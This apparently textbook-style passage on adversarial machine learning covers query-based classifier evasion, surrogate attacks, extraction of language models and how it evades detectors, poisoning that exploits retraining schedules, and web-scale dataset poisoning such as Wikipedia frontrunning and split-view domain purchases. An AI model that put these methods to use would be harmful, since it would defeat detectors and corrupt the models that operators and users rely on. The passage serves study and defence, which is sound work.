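Suppose the blocked class is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of feature changes, as in Lowd and Meek's problem. The attacker keeps a lower bound on c*, below which everything is blocked, and an upper bound, the cost of an accepted point they have already found. They pick a cost C between the two bounds and query the 2D points reached by raising or lowering one of the D features until the cost is C.

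If the classifier blocks all the queried points, it also blocks every point between them, because the blocked region is convex. Those points include everything that costs C or less, so C becomes the new lower bound. If the classifier accepts one of the queried points, C becomes the new upper bound, and the attacker can drop every direction already blocked at that cost. The attacker repeats this until the upper bound is within a factor of 1 + ε of the lower bound.

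The search along one direction is very fast. Suppose a spammer changes a message in one particular way and knows that the cheapest accepted version loses between 1 and 1,000 dollars in sales. The true figure is 200 dollars, and the spammer wants to get within 10% of it. Each query tests a version whose loss is the geometric mean of the two current bounds, √(lower × upper).

| Query | Cost tried | Response | Remaining range | Upper ÷ lower |
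|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | blocked | 31.6–1,000 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 177.8 | blocked | 177.8–1,000 | 5.62 |
| 3 | 421.7 | accepted | 177.8–421.7 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 273.8 | accepted | 177.8–273.8 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 220.7 | accepted | 177.8–220.7 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 198.1 | blocked | 198.1–220.7 | 1.11 |
| 7 | 209.1 | accepted | 198.1–209.1 | 1.06 |

Each query replaces the ratio between the bounds with its square root. If the ratio starts at G, the number of queries needed is

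L = ⌈log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε))⌉

which is 7 for G = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. If the range had been a factor of a million, one more query would have been enough.

The number of directions matters much more. A detector with 1,000 features has 2,000 directions, so the full search could take up to 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features, which is 1,000 here.

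When the accepted class is the convex one, as with the anomaly detectors, the search is harder because the accepted point closest to the attacker's preferred input need not lie along any of those directions. Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method that takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but with 1,000 features it is about 10¹⁵ queries.

How the attacker measures cost also matters. The table covers costs of the form (Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 is the weighted sum and p = 2 is straight-line distance.

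| Cost | Blocked class convex | Accepted class convex |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | polynomial for any ε | polynomial for any ε, by a randomised method |
| p > 1 | exponential for small ε | polynomial for any ε, by a randomised method |
| p < 1 | polynomial for any ε | no general method |

When changes are measured by straight-line distance and the blocked class is convex, getting within 10% of the minimum distance can take more than 10³⁷ queries with 100 features. If changes are instead measured by their total across features, the points at a given total form a diamond with two corners per feature, and checking the corners is enough to tell whether any point on the diamond is accepted. The points at a given straight-line distance form a sphere, and a small gap in the blocked region could be in any direction. The 10³⁷ figure is a worst case over all classifiers with a convex blocked class. An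 attacker who knows that the classifier is linear can learn its weights and calculate the nearest accepted point.

These results assume that the attacker can query any feature vector, receives reliable answers and faces a classifier that does not change. A spammer, however, can only send real emails. Nelson and colleagues expect such obstacles to make their algorithms hard to use in practice.

### Why evasion can need less information than copying the model

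Recovering a classifier requires locating its whole boundary, which for convex classes in general takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features. An attacker can evade it with a single point that is accepted and close enough to the attacker's preferred input under every classifier consistent with the responses so far, even if those classifiers disagree about almost everything else.

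The multi-direction search uses this by never querying a point with a higher cost than one already accepted. Lowd and Meek's method for word-presence features similarly finds a low-cost message without determining which words matter. A model that is hard to copy may therefore still be easy to evade, although *Classifier Evasion* reports that the two tasks take about the same number of queries for linear classifiers.

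### Surrogate models

An attacker who can make few queries, or none, can do most of the work on a surrogate:

1. Collect inputs like those the target handles, and label them by hand, from public sources or by querying the target.
2. Train a stand-in model on them, or download a model that someone has trained for a similar task.
3. Prepare the attack on the stand-in, using its parameters and gradients freely.
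4. Send the finished input to the target.

The attack on PDFrate followed these steps without any queries during preparation. Its success depended on transferability, the degree to which an attack prepared on a surrogate also works on the target.

For linear models, we can calculate what an inaccurate surrogate costs the attacker. Let w be the target's weights, m the margin to overcome, and θ the angle between w and the surrogate's weights. An attacker who moves straight down the surrogate's score needs to move a distance of

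m / (‖w‖ cos θ)

to get past the target. With perfect knowledge, cos θ is 1, and the distance for the four-feature detector is 0.80. A crude surrogate that gives all four features the same weight has cos θ = 0.9, so the distance rises only to 0.89. At 60 degrees the attacker would have to move twice as far as with perfect knowledge, and at 90 degrees or more the attack would never work.

Attacks on neural networks also transfer best when the surrogate and target models have similar decision boundaries around the input. Suya and colleagues report that almost all attacks with a large perturbation budget succeed nearly every time against ordinary image classifiers, but that halving the budget can bring the success rate below 60%. Attacks transfer less well when the surrogate's training data have little in common with the target's. Forcing a particular wrong label is also harder than causing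 any wrong label, and models trained to resist attacks are harder to fool.

Success against the local surrogate models is a poor predictor of success against the target. In one experiment, an attack fooled the local models almost immediately, but its success against the target kept rising long afterwards. Another attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Running longer does not always help, though. Against a hardened target, success peaked after about ten steps, while the attack's score on the local models kept improving.

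Suya and colleagues also sort attacks by how much data the attacker starts with and how closely it resembles the target's training data. Combining these with the kinds of query access gives 24 settings, and they found no published attacks for half of them. The missing half includes every setting in which the attacker has plenty of data that resembles the target's only partly or not at all. They consider this perhaps the most realistic case, so published success rates may be weak evidence of how well attacks work in it.

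Surrogates can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In a comparison by Suya and colleagues, an attack that used only queries succeeded every time but needed 2,317 queries on average. A second attack first sent inputs prepared on four surrogates and used the query attack only when those inputs failed. It also succeeded every time, with an average of 117 queries. If each query has a 0.1% chance of getting the attacker blocked, the chance of avoiding a block is about 10% over 2,317 queries and 89% over 117.

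### Extracting language models

Labelling the surrogate's training data by querying the target is a form of model extraction. Many extraction attackers just want a cheap copy of an expensive model and don't plan to evade it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes accuracy extraction, where the copy should match the target on ordinary inputs, from fidelity extraction, where it should match even on adversarial ones. An attacker preparing an evasion needs something closer to fidelity, at least around the inputs they plan to use. Attackers can sometimes recover actual parameters too. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used carefully designed queries to obtain part of the weights of production language models.

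*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways to copy a language model that returns only text. The target had 70 billion parameters and the copies had 8 billion. With 1,000 queries, the copies averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six standard tests. Each copy started out as a capable model, so these scores alone do not show how much it learned from the target.

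Two methods produced models with similar test scores but different degrees of resemblance to the target's responses. Model Leeching scored 61.05% on the tests and 0.073 on a measure of resemblance, while QEDKS scored 59.10% and 0.349. Model Leeching trains on answers extracted from the target's responses, and QEDKS trains on the full text.

More queries did not reliably produce a better copy. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 for four of the methods, test accuracy stayed about level for one, rose slightly for another and fell for the other two. An attacker can always discard extra responses, so this is a weakness of the training methods and does not mean that a larger query limit is safe.

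Defenders can alter a model's responses to make them less useful for training a copy, but the effect depends on the attack. One such defence, ADS, weakened copies made by QEDKS but had little effect on those made by two other methods. Other defences put a hidden statistical mark in the responses, meant to carry over to the copy, but the mark often failed to survive training. When the mark did survive, the attacker could weaken it by translating the responses into French and back before training on them. For one marking method, this also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%.

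*Let Them Steal* (2026) assumes that the attacker can make only a limited number of queries. Attackers often choose the queries they expect to be most informative, and the proposed defence steers them towards knowledge that is of little use to a copied model.

### Detecting the queries

An evasion attacker's queries tend to be similar. In the multi-direction search, every query is the same message with one feature changed. Stateful detectors look for such runs of similar inputs, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that they may also flag benign runs, such as successive stills from a security camera. Attackers have already found ways to evade Blacklight, one of these detectors.

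Extraction queries can be varied and individually ordinary, so the detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) examines 1,500 queries at a time. It represents each query as a vector that captures its meaning, then measures how much the batch differs from past legitimate traffic. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of legitimate batches, which would mean about two false alarms a day for a service that receives a million queries daily.

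| Attacker's share of the batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

An attacker who needs 1,000 responses could stay at 5% of traffic by sending 75 queries in each of 14 batches of 1,500. If each batch had an independent 59% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker would almost certainly trigger at least one. But the 59% is an average over 14 pairings of attack and legitimate traffic, and some attacks resemble ordinary use much more closely than others. An alarm also applies to the whole batch, so the operator has to work out which 75 queries came from the attacker.

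Liu, Guo and Dong also tested attackers who chose queries that looked more like legitimate traffic. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% for one version of the attack and to 78% for another. Both attackers got a worse copy, whose accuracy on a film-review task fell from 76% to about 67%. Liu, Guo and Dong note that stronger attackers might lose less accuracy. In the later benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the same detector recognised the distinctive follow-up questions that QEDKS generates but could barely distinguish legitimate traffic from an attack that drew its queries from a fixed pool of ordinary tasks.

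The detector also needs clean examples of legitimate traffic. When attack queries made up 1% of those examples, the detection rate for batches in which the attacker had a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the examples, the detector caught almost none of those batches and raised false alarms on 62.7% of legitimate ones. An attacker who starts querying before the operator collects the examples can therefore poison the detector with the same queries that copy the model.

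## What the retraining policy gives the attacker

An attacker who plans to poison a query detector before the operator collects the clean examples needs some idea of when that will happen. The date is part of the retraining policy, the rules for updating a model after it goes into use. A policy specifies when to retrain, where new data come from, how they are labelled, whether the current model filters them, and how old data are weighted or deleted. An attacker can learn any of these, and each affects how much the attacker can achieve with a given amount of control.

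### Five parts of the policy

A spammer who sends innocent messages to prepare the company's filter for a later campaign benefits from knowing that the filter retrains every Monday. A spammer who doesn't know the schedule has to keep sending these messages or risk starting the campaign before the filter has retrained on them.

An attacker who knows where the new training data comes from can send poison there. Suppose the company receives 100,000 messages a week but retrains only on the 2,000 that reach its sales address. To write 1% of the new training data, the attacker needs about 20 messages if they all go to that address, but about 1,000 if they are spread across the company's addresses in proportion to normal mail.

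Labelling rules can give an outsider some influence over labels. If the company treats mail as legitimate unless someone presses the junk button, an attacker can get a "ham" label by sending something that nobody reports. Users also correct some mistakes more often than others. Huang and colleagues note that SpamBayes users may pick out attack messages among their normal mail, but are less likely to notice legitimate mail that the filter has labelled spam. An attacker who gets a competitor's mail blocked can therefore expect the mistake to last, and if unreported messages keep the label the filter gave them, the next filter will train on the wrong label. If a chatbot's developer trains on users' ratings, attackers can open accounts and supply labels themselves.

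If the current model filters the new data, the attacker has to make poisoned examples that this model accepts. That limits what one round of poisoning can do, but any examples that get through will alter the model that filters the next round.

What the company does with old data determines how much poison the attacker needs and how long it lasts. If the company trains only on the last four weeks of mail, the attacker has to renew the poison every month. If the company keeps everything, the poison stays too, but an attacker who arrives late needs more of it, because 101 messages are 1% of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.1% of a set of 100,000.

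### Dragging a detector towards a target

We can calculate the effect of keeping or deleting old data for a simple anomaly detector. It accepts any point within a distance R of the mean of its n training points, and adds every point it accepts to the training set. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point that lies a distance D outside this sphere, so the mean has to move by D. The attacker supplies all the new data from the start of the attack.

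The attacker's best choice is always the point on the surface of the sphere nearest the target. Any point further out would fail the filter, and any other point inside would pull the mean less far in the right direction. If the detector keeps all its data and gives every point equal weight, the first attack point moves the mean by R/(n + 1), the second by R/(n + 2), and so on. After i points, the mean has moved

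R/(n + 1) + R/(n + 2) + … + R/(n + i) ≈ R · ln((n + i)/n)

Setting this equal to D gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≈ n(e^(D/R) − 1)

Nelson derived this exponential bound for a detector that never discards data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors whose training set stays the same size. In the simplest version, each new point always has weight 1/n, however many have come before it. Every attack point then moves the mean by R/n, and the attacker needs only nD/R points. For n = 1,000:

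| Distance to move the mean | All data kept | Each new point has weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18R | 197 | 180 |
| R | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3R | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5R | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The rule for choosing which points to delete makes little difference. Kloft and Laskov show that deleting a random point gives the same result on average, and that deleting the oldest is no safer. They also simulated deleting the existing point nearest to the new one, which might seem safer because it keeps the data varied. The mean still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and with many features it moved even faster than when each new point had weight 1/n.

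The schedule matters as well. So far, the detector has updated after every point. If it retrains in batches, all the points in a batch have to fit inside the current sphere, so one retraining can't move the mean by as much as R. Nelson shows that with T retrainings and all data kept, the attacker needs

n((1 − D/(RT))^(−T) − 1)

points. To move the mean by 3R in a year with n = 1,000, the attacker needs 255,000 points if the detector retrains quarterly, but only about 21,000 if it retrains weekly. With three retrainings or fewer, no number of points is enough.

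These calculations assume that the radius never changes and that the attacker knows the detector's exact state after every update, writes all the new data and can produce any point on the sphere. Real attackers face more obstacles. Kloft and Laskov attacked a detector for malicious web requests that represented each request by its three-byte sequences. Finding the request that best matches a chosen point is NP-hard in that setting, so they approximated the points by joining pieces of real requests, which can produce conspicuously long ones. Their attack on the version that deletes the nearest point progressed about half as fast as the weight-1/n formula predicts. Attacks for 20 different exploits still all succeeded, and none required the attacker to replace more than 35% of the original number of training points.

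### When honest data keep arriving

An attacker who supplies only part of the new data has to work against the rest. Suppose each new point has weight 1/n and comes from the attacker with probability ν. If the mean is already a distance D from where it started, an attack point pushes it R/n further, while an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when νR = (1 − ν)D, so in expectation the mean can never move further than

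D = R · ν/(1 − ν)

With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the mean by about 0.05R, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3R takes 75% of the data. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, because an attacker with too small a share will fail even with unlimited time. Every honest point counteracts the attack on the mean, so the attacker's fraction of the data is the right measure of control here, unlike with a backdoor that has a rare trigger.

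The guarantee requires the detector to train on all the honest data. If it trains only on points inside the current sphere, moving the sphere leaves some honest points outside, and these no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard, in which the operator monitors the false positive rate and, if it exceeds a limit α, restores a safe version of the detector and suspends learning. The maximum expected movement then becomes

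D = R · (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For α = 0.5% and an attacker with 15.2% of the data, this is 0.185R, compared with 0.179R if the detector accepted every honest point.

In tests on real web traffic, the 20 exploits lay between 0.058R and 0.179R outside the sphere, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulated attack using the hardest exploit, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%, as the theory predicts. An attacker might be able to reach such a share on a quiet website, but a busy one might receive too much legitimate traffic.

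At these distances, keeping all the data would have done little to protect this detector. Under the exponential formula, keeping everything helps substantially only when the target is far from normal behaviour. At 0.179R with 1,000 training points, the attacker needs 196 points if the detector keeps everything and 179 if it doesn't.

A detector that keeps every training point also adapts slowly when ordinary behaviour changes. Suppose it has 100,000 training points when ordinary behaviour shifts slightly. After 10,000 new points, the mean will have moved only 9% of the way to its new position. If each new point had weight 1/1,000, the mean would be 63% of the way there after 1,000 points, and almost all the way after 10,000. Recovery from an attack is slow for the same reason. After the attack that moved the mean by 3R, the detector that kept everything would need about 20,000 honest points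 to halve the displacement, compared with about 700 for the detector with fixed weights. The operator would have to add these points by hand, because the displaced sphere would exclude most of them. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large training set of fixed size as a compromise.

### The Boiling Frog attack

Nelson tested gradual poisoning on the PCA detector for network traffic. A single week of locally informed poisoning had raised the detector's rate of missed floods from 3.67% to 28%. In the longer attack, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything that its current version flagged as anomalous. The attacker began with a little extra traffic and added more each week. Researchers call this Boiling Frog poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that is heated slowly enough.

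The growth rate in the experiment is the factor by which average traffic on the attacked links rose each week. The last column gives results for Antidote, the more robust detector.

| Weekly growth rate | Floods missed by the PCA detector | Floods missed by Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | slow rise over many weeks | under 20% after ten weeks |
| 1.02 | over 50% after ten weeks | under 20% after ten weeks |
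| 1.05 | 50% after three weeks | peak within a few weeks, then a decline |
| 1.15 | over 70% after three weeks | peak within a few weeks, then a decline |

The filter did little to stop the attack, because it compared each week's traffic with a model that had already trained on the previous week's poison. At the three slower rates, the PCA detector rejected only about 5% of the poisoned data. At a rate of 1.15, it rejected more at first, but after a month rejections had fallen to about 5% as well. Antidote rejected more of the poison as the fast attacks went on, so they eventually lost their effect.

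The attacker had to raise average traffic by about 18% in a single week to make the PCA detector miss half of the floods. Nelson contrasts this with growth of 5% a week, which achieved the same result over three weeks. But 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, and 2% a week compounds to about 22% after ten, so gradual poisoning may save the attacker little traffic overall. Its main benefit is that it avoids a large jump in any single week. To plan it, the attacker has to know that the detector retrains weekly and filters data with its previous version.

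The multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. On the real data, the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker, so Nelson could not reliably measure how poisoning affected it.

### Firewalls that learn from live traffic

A more recent example is a web firewall that learns which values each field of a website normally receives and blocks everything else. If a username field has only received letters and digits, the firewall will block a username containing a quotation mark, which many database attacks need. *WAPP* (2026) measured how malicious requests in the training traffic affect such a firewall. These requests had already got past an existing firewall and received normal responses from the website.

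The first test used the username field of a deliberately vulnerable practice site, with 990 legitimate requests and no safeguards on learning. The middle column gives the approximate number of requests for each poisoned share.

| Poisoned share | Malicious requests | Attacks the learned rule let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

A rule that permits every character in its training data is very easy to poison, because one request can widen it and legitimate requests never narrow it. On a free-text comment field, the learned rule let through 30% of attacks even without poisoning, because legitimate comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks.

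*WAPP* then tested seven checks on what the firewall may learn from. Three of them require at least 50 observations, from at least 50 internet addresses, spread over at least 12 hours. Another permits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values seen for that field. The study scored resilience by combining the share of attacks let through with the share of rules that accept at least one attack. On a dataset in which about 10% of the training requests were malicious, using all seven checks raised this score from 53% to 90%. Kruegel and Vigna's 2003 method of profiling web requests scored 62%.

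Some checks protect more than others once the attacker knows about them. The thresholds for observations, addresses and hours match values in a commercial firewall vendor's public documentation, so an attacker could look them up. The study simulated an attacker who met the address and time requirements by sending requests from 60 addresses over more than 12 hours. The attack still failed because the character the attacker wanted the rule to permit never appeared in more than 50% of the values. If honest users never type that character, the attacker has to send nine requests for every honest one to reach the 90% threshold, and knowing the threshold doesn't reduce that number. On a busy site, sending that many requests is much harder than renting 60 addresses.

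But the 90% rule also blocks many honest users. With the default checks on, the firewall rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the poisoning test. In another test, it blocked the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few earlier comments had contained a comma or an exclamation mark. In a separate test with 43 legitimate usernames, lowering the threshold to 10% eliminated the false positives, and the firewall still blocked all 13 genuine attacks. But at 10%, an attacker needs only one request for every nine honest ones, instead of the nine for every honest one needed at 90%. All these results come from three test applications with artificial traffic, so the exact percentages may differ on a working website.

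### Timing in place of access

The schedule can be even more useful to someone poisoning a dataset collected from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two attacks in which the attacker needs only a small amount of well-timed control, rather than large-scale access.

Wikipedia is a common source of training text. Anyone can edit it, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within a few minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots of the site, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software copies articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady and publicly visible rate, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will copy a particular article. An edit made just before then will stay in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. Carlini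 and colleagues call this frontrunning.

Suppose a malicious edit survives for five minutes. If the attacker makes it at a random time, the chance that a snapshot captures it is about 1 in 4,300. If the attacker knows the minute of the snapshot, capture is nearly certain. The attacker has the same control over the article in both cases.

The second attack, split-view poisoning, exploits the gap between when a curator compiles a dataset and when someone downloads it. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can replace its pictures. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release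 an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

The attacker cannot change the captions but can choose domains whose pictures already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. In 60% of cases, a model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted. A similar attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and logged requests, and in six months they counted over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack on the two datasets they checked.

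Publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, would stop split-view poisoning, but it would also reject pictures that their owners had only resized or compressed again. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a copy downloaded nine months after its release, about 183 million images had changed. For Wikipedia, they propose taking articles in random order, which makes the attacker's knowledge less precise, or waiting before including an edit, which gives volunteers time to remove it.

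After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten original datasets added the integrity checks that the researchers had recommended, and the most popular download tool added support for them. Three other datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, still had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues revised it. Later research has also made small amounts of control look more dangerous. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a simple backdoor, and a small group could plausibly place that many with well-timed edits.

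### How quickly the attacker's information goes stale

Retraining can also work against the attacker, because it may change the filter weights that a spammer has spent weeks learning. Huang and colleagues write that retraining can be an effective defence against attackers who study a detector and adapt to it, but they don't measure the benefit.

For a linear filter, we can use the earlier formula for an inaccurate surrogate to estimate how much retraining hinders an attacker with old weights. An attacker who uses last week's weights has to change a message 1/cos θ times as much as one who knows this week's, where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If retraining turns the weights by 10 degrees, the attacker has to change the message only 1.5% more. A filter that keeps a year of mail and adds a week at a time will probably change very little each week. Keeping old data can thus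 make poisoning harder but leave the attacker's information useful for longer. Deleting old data quickly has the opposite effects, at least if the data are changing.

One form of continual updating has stronger theoretical support. Nelson describes a defender who combines the predictions of several classifiers and, after learning the true label of each message, gives more weight to those that have performed well. Even if the attacker uses everything that happened in earlier rounds, over K messages a standard method of combining M classifiers makes on average at most √(K ln M / 2) more mistakes than the best single classifier. With ten classifiers and 10,000 messages, that is at most about 107 extra mistakes, or roughly 1% of the messages. An attacker therefore has to find messages that defeat all ten. But the defender has to learn the true labels, which an attacker may be able to influence,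 and the guarantee is of little use if even the best classifier performs badly.

Retraining after an attack also requires that malicious data still differ from honest data. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that strict classifiers can make this harder. A classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs is difficult to evade, but an attacker who succeeds has learned to produce inputs almost identical to honest ones, and a retrained model may be unable to separate them. Sethi et al. recommend concealing which features are important and leaving some informative ones out of the deployed model, so that attackers have no reason to disguise them. The defender can then use those features to detect the attack and retrain.

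The attack on PDFrate gives some reason for doubt, because changing the known features of a file also disguised it from a model that used 67 undisclosed features. But PDFrate had not trained on any of those disguised files when it scored them. Sethi and colleagues ask what a defender can recover after collecting examples of the attack, which the PDFrate experiment did not test.

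## Specifying and measuring information and control together

The attackers in the PDFrate experiment all knew the same features and could change the same ones. To measure the effect of limiting which features attackers know or which they can change, researchers need a description of the attacker in which each limit can vary separately. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposed one, named FAIL after its four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The paper also tested attackers under one restriction at a time.

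### The four dimensions of FAIL

FAIL describes an attacker by two sets of an object's features, an algorithm, and a set of training examples.

| Dimension | Formal definition | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Features | R = {xᵢ : xᵢ is readable} | Which features could the defender keep secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? |
| Algorithm | A′, the algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack | Does the attacker know the type of algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters? |
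| Instances | S′, the labelled training examples available to the attacker | Does the attacker know all of the training set, or part of it? Are the known examples enough to train a reliable surrogate? |
| Leverage | W = {xᵢ : xᵢ is writable} | Which features can the attacker modify, and what side effects do the changes have? |

Features, algorithm and instances count as information, and leverage counts as control. The first three determine the attacker's surrogate model, which the attacker builds by training algorithm A′ on instances S′ with only the features in R.

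R and W need not match. A spammer may know that a filter considers the age of the sender's domain but be unable to change that age. An attacker can also change a feature without knowing that it exists, as when adding text to a PDF changes the file's size. A poisoner who can write few features may need to add more examples, because the features they cannot write may cancel out the effect of those they can.

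Suciu and colleagues treat the number of poisoned examples, like the number of queries, as a budget constraint on a particular attack rather than as one of the four FAIL dimensions. A FAIL description without budgets therefore does not distinguish a spammer who can send ten messages from one who can send ten thousand.

### The StingRay attack

To compare attackers, the researchers needed a poisoning attack that would run at any level of knowledge and leverage. They designed StingRay, which makes a model misclassify one chosen target without altering the target itself. Suppose the target is a malicious Android app that the attacker wants a detector to pass. The attacker trains a surrogate, then repeats the following steps:

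1. Choose a harmless app that resembles the target.
2. Copy a few of the target's features into it, such as a permission it requests.
3. Add the altered app to the surrogate's training data and retrain.

The attacker stops when the surrogate passes the target or the budget runs out. If the surrogate's overall performance has fallen too far by then, the attacker abandons the attempt, because widespread errors would draw attention. Dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's measures this collateral damage, so 1.00 means no damage.

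The attacker cannot choose labels, so StingRay works only if the altered apps are still labeled harmless. To test this, Suciu and colleagues built altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals were rated harmless, 89% were also rated harmless.

### Four applications

The researchers first gave the attacker full knowledge. Success here means that the victim's model misclassified the chosen target.

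| Application | Attacks | Most poisoned examples allowed | Success | Performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 100 | 64 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Detecting Android malware (Drebin) | 1,717 | 425 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 1,932 | 20 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Predicting which organisations will suffer a data breach | 2,002 | 50 | 34% | 0.98 |

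Full knowledge helped the attacker little against the exploit predictor, which combined Twitter posts with entries in public vulnerability databases. The attacker could post tweets but could not edit the databases or add new flaws to them, and ran out of budget unless the training data contained other flaws similar to the target.

The breach predictor's 34% is an average over two scenarios. The predictor used blacklists, which record internet addresses linked to malicious activity. In one scenario, the attacker had compromised a single blacklist and could alter the records of many organisations on it. In the other, the attacker had broken into a few organisations and could damage their reputations on every blacklist. The attack succeeded 5% of the time in the scenario with fewer writable features, evidently the single blacklist, and 63% in the other. It was far more successful when the attacker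 could change more features of a few training examples than when they could change a few features of many. The attacker had complete knowledge in both scenarios, so the difference came from control.

### Restricting one dimension at a time

Suciu and colleagues then restricted each dimension for the photograph classifier and the malware detector. They did the same for JSMA, an older evasion attack, against a network that read handwritten digits. JSMA changes the pixels that most strongly push a network towards a chosen wrong answer. The StingRay columns count only attacks that the attacker launched after seeing them work on the surrogate, while the JSMA column counts every attempt.

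| Restriction | StingRay, malware | StingRay, photographs | JSMA, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Features | 12% with 60% known; 3% with 20% known | 63% with 61% known; 71% with 34% known | 3% with 68% known; 7% with 38% known |
| Algorithm | 33% with another training method; 35% with the wrong settings | 65% with fewer layers; 67% with narrower layers | 10% with fewer layers; 20% with narrower layers |
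| Instances, part of the real training set | 27% with a tenth | 68% with 70% | 18% with 70% |
| Instances, including substitutes | 21–29%, all substitutes | 62–69%, mostly real | 18–19%, mostly real |
| Leverage | 32% with about 40% writable | 70–78% at three levels | 4% with 18% writable; 34% with 41%; 80% with 62% |

For the malware detector, ignorance of the features reduced the attacker's success the most. It also led the attacker to overestimate the chance of success. When the attacker knew 60% of the features, 77% of attacks worked on the surrogate, but only 12% of all attempts worked on the real detector. With 20% of the features, the figures were 79% and 3%.

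Secret features therefore seem to have protected Drebin but not PDFrate. The systems and attacks differed in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that PDFrate's features largely duplicated one another. Many of Drebin's 545,333 features record something specific, such as one web address, and the remaining features may contain no substitute for it. Photographs, like PDFrate's files, contain redundant information, because the middle of a picture often shows what the object is. Cropping away two thirds of the pixels left StingRay about as successful as before.

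The malware results also include attackers with two restrictions at once:

| Training apps known | All features writable | About 40% writable |
|---|---|---|
| 85,148 (all) | 50% | 32% |
| 8,514 | 27% | 16% |

Knowing only a tenth of the apps cut the attacker's success rate from 50% to 27%, and the limit on leverage cut it from 50% to 32%. If the two effects were independent, an attacker under both restrictions would succeed about 17% of the time (50% × 27/50 × 32/50). The measured rate was 16%. In this case, at least, the effects of information and control were roughly independent, and restricting both helped the defender more than restricting either alone.

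For photographs, none of the restrictions clearly mattered. Suciu and colleagues report that the attack's success rate rose from 70% to 78% with limited leverage, and suggest that smaller changes left the poisoned pictures less conspicuous. But with 100 targets, a 70% success rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the rise could be chance.

### Why the older attack transferred badly

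Papernot and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for a black-box attack that used a surrogate. In the FAIL experiments, JSMA reached 80% when the attacker had the target's exact model, but no more than 20% when the attacker had to train a surrogate with a different architecture or different data. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two surrogate results to the earlier attacker's training set, which made the surrogate a closer copy because the attacker generated artificial examples and queried the target for their labels. The attackers in the FAIL experiments did not do this, so part of the gap reflects query access, which FAIL does not treat as a separate dimension.

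Local success was again a poor guide to transfer. With the shallower network, 99% of the attacks succeeded locally but only 10% succeeded on the target. With the narrower network, the figures were 82% and 20%. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the surrogate's complexity and the target's inherent vulnerability as the two main influences on transferability, for both poisoning and evasion. FAIL describes only the attacker, not the target's vulnerability, so results for one attacker profile may not carry over to a different model.

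### Assumptions that earlier papers left unstated

The FAIL paper includes an audit of nine published attacks. For each dimension, Suciu and colleagues asked whether the original paper specified the attacker's limits and, if so, whether it tested the attack under different limits. Counting their answers gives the following totals:

| Dimension | Not specified | Specified but not tested | Specified and tested | Irrelevant |
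|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
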